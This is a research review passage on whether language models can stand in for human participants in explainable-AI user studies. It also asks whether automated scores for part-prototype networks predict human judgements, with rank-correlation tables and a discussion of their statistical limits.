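A model can rank explanations correctly even when all its scores are wrong. Suppose people reach 64% accuracy with explanation A and 59% with B, while a language model reaches 84% and 80%. The model's scores are 20 and 21 points too high, but A still ranks first. If people had reached 63.5% with B, the same errors would give the model 84% and 84.5%, and B would rank first. The model preserves the order as long as its errors differ by less than the human results do.

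| Study | Task | Human result to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Learn a rule from examples and apply it to new cases | Counterfactuals, then causal explanations, then no explanation |
| Reliance | Guess from personal data whether someone earns over $50,000 | Nearest neighbours, then no AI advice, then feature weights |
| Engagement | Rate the chance of going to see a recommended film | Order of six kinds of explanation |
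| Model improvement | Edit the training data of a diabetes classifier | Information on data and model together, then on data, then on model |
| Recourse | Rate willingness to make changes to get a loan | Less willingness for larger changes |

The reliance study is the most relevant to example-based explanations. Each language model judged 416 cases under each condition. In the nearest-neighbour condition, the model also received the AI's prediction and two similar training cases, each with its true label and the AI's prediction for it. The engagement study also includes neighbours, but these are other film viewers with similar tastes.

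The next table gives the rank correlation between each model's order and the human order, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The recourse column instead gives the correlation between smaller changes and greater willingness.

| Model | Teaching | Reliance | Engagement | Model improvement | Recourse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
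| Qwen3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| o4-mini | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
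| Claude 4.8 Opus | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | −0.50 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

These numbers are less precise than they look because three of the studies compare only three conditions, which have six possible orders. A random order would match the human one a sixth of the time and correlate positively with it half the time. As a group, the 14 models did better than chance. Eight recovered the exact human order for teaching, four for reliance and six for model improvement. Only GPT-5 mini recovered all three, and its lead may partly be luck because it is the best of 14.

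In the reliance study, every language model did better with nearest neighbours than with feature weights, as people did. But most of the models ranked the condition without AI advice differently from people, so their results matched human results less often on whether an explanation helped at all.

In the recourse column, unlike the others, a higher value doesn't always mean closer agreement with people. A value of 1 would mean that willingness depended entirely on the size of the changes, but in the original study people's willingness was only moderately related to size. Including this column therefore makes the averages harder to interpret.

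#### Where the stand-ins failed

In a second version of the reliance study, language models had to identify a person's profession from a short biography. They were so accurate without help that explanations could add little. Kenny and colleagues moved this result to an appendix, so the averages don't include it. The same problem could arise with bird photographs, because a language model may already recognise a woodpecker without the prototypes, even if the researchers hide the species names.

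Of the four comparisons between models' and people's rankings of the explanations, the one for model improvement was the least reliable. Only five models had a confidence interval entirely above zero, and two ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order from people. Kenny and colleagues used a language model to review 420 of the attempts to improve the classifier, and 21% were flagged as contradicting the numbers in the prompt. Only 40 attempts beat the best earlier result, 19 of them by just one correct case out of 116.

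Language models also agreed with people more often when the human results were further apart. Across 26 pairs of conditions, the rank correlation between the size of the human difference and the share of models that agreed with the human result was 0.54. The models are thus least reliable when two methods are nearly equal, which is also when a user study needs the most participants and replacing it would save the most. Some of the models' apparent errors may not be errors, since not every difference in the human studies was statistically significant.

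Collecting more responses from a language model can make its ranking more stable without making it agree better with people's. With 100 responses per condition, a model's ranking matched its own full-data ranking on about 93% of pairs.

Kenny and colleagues expect their method to complement user testing, not replace it. They suggest using it to filter explanations, with some ranking, to make a shortlist for a pilot study with people. None of their five studies tested whether two image patches look alike, so the results provide little evidence about part-prototype networks.

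### Five part-prototype methods, ranked by score and by people

No published study appears to have computed automated scores and collected human results for the same trained part-prototype networks. The nearest substitute is to compare separate studies by Huang and colleagues and by Davoodi and colleagues, which both tested TesNet, Deformable ProtoPNet, ProtoPool, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

Huang and colleagues' consistency score gives the same order with all five underlying networks. The table shows this order beside the ranks from Davoodi and colleagues' experiments. In the free-choice version of the similarity task, workers could also answer "both" or "none".

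| Method | Part consistency | Prototype acceptable | Match similar, free choice | Match similar, forced choice | Class guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| ProtoPool | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| ProtoPNet | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ProtoTree | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | – |
| Rank correlation with part consistency | – | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

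The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × S / (n × (n² − 1)), where n is the number of methods and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. For acceptable prototypes, the differences are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3, so S is 20 and the correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0.

TesNet ranks first on most measures in both studies, but the consistency score doesn't predict how the other methods rank. ProtoTree comes last for consistency and second for acceptable prototypes. The score is poorly suited to ProtoTree's shared prototypes, but even without ProtoTree, its correlations with the first three human results in the table are only 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The stability score is no better a predictor. With ResNet34, its correlations with the four human results, in the order of the table, are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4.

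These figures are weak evidence against the scores. With five methods, only a perfectly matching or perfectly reversed order would be statistically significant, and with four, no order would be. Small differences between methods can also change the correlation a great deal. The 0.5 for similarity would fall to 0.2 if Deformable ProtoPNet (35.03%) and ProtoTree (34.97%) swapped places.

The studies also differ in ways that could change the order:

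- Huang and colleagues scored networks trained on birds, while Davoodi and colleagues pooled results from three datasets.
- Davoodi and colleagues used ResNet-18, which is not among the five underlying networks in the other study.
- Davoodi and colleagues' ProtoPool reached only 49.5% accuracy on cars, well short of the 70% they had set as a minimum, so its low human results may partly reflect a poorly trained model.
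- The score uses a fixed box around the best match, but workers saw an outline of the strongest part of the heat map.

Judging whether a prototype is acceptable also differs from measuring part consistency. Workers saw the prototype by itself, so they would accept a clear picture of a head even if the prototype matched wings and feet in other photographs. The similarity question is closer to part consistency because both concern what a prototype matches in other photographs.

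An automated score also can't match human results more closely than those results match one another. The two versions of the similarity experiment have a rank correlation of only 0.7, although they differ mainly in the answers allowed. Other studies disagree more sharply. ProtoTree did better than ProtoPNet when Davoodi and colleagues' workers judged single prototypes, but worse in the studies of Sinhamahapatra and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues. A single score can't predict both outcomes, so researchers need to say which human task it is meant to predict.

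A direct test would compare individual prototypes rather than whole methods. Researchers could compute the purity and part consistency of a few hundred prototypes, ask people to judge the same prototypes and their matches, and correlate the scores with the judgements. This would give hundreds of data points instead of five. It would also show whether people reject the prototypes with low scores, which is the evidence needed to justify filtering prototypes by score. Davoodi and colleagues have published their anonymised responses, so part of the human data may already exist.
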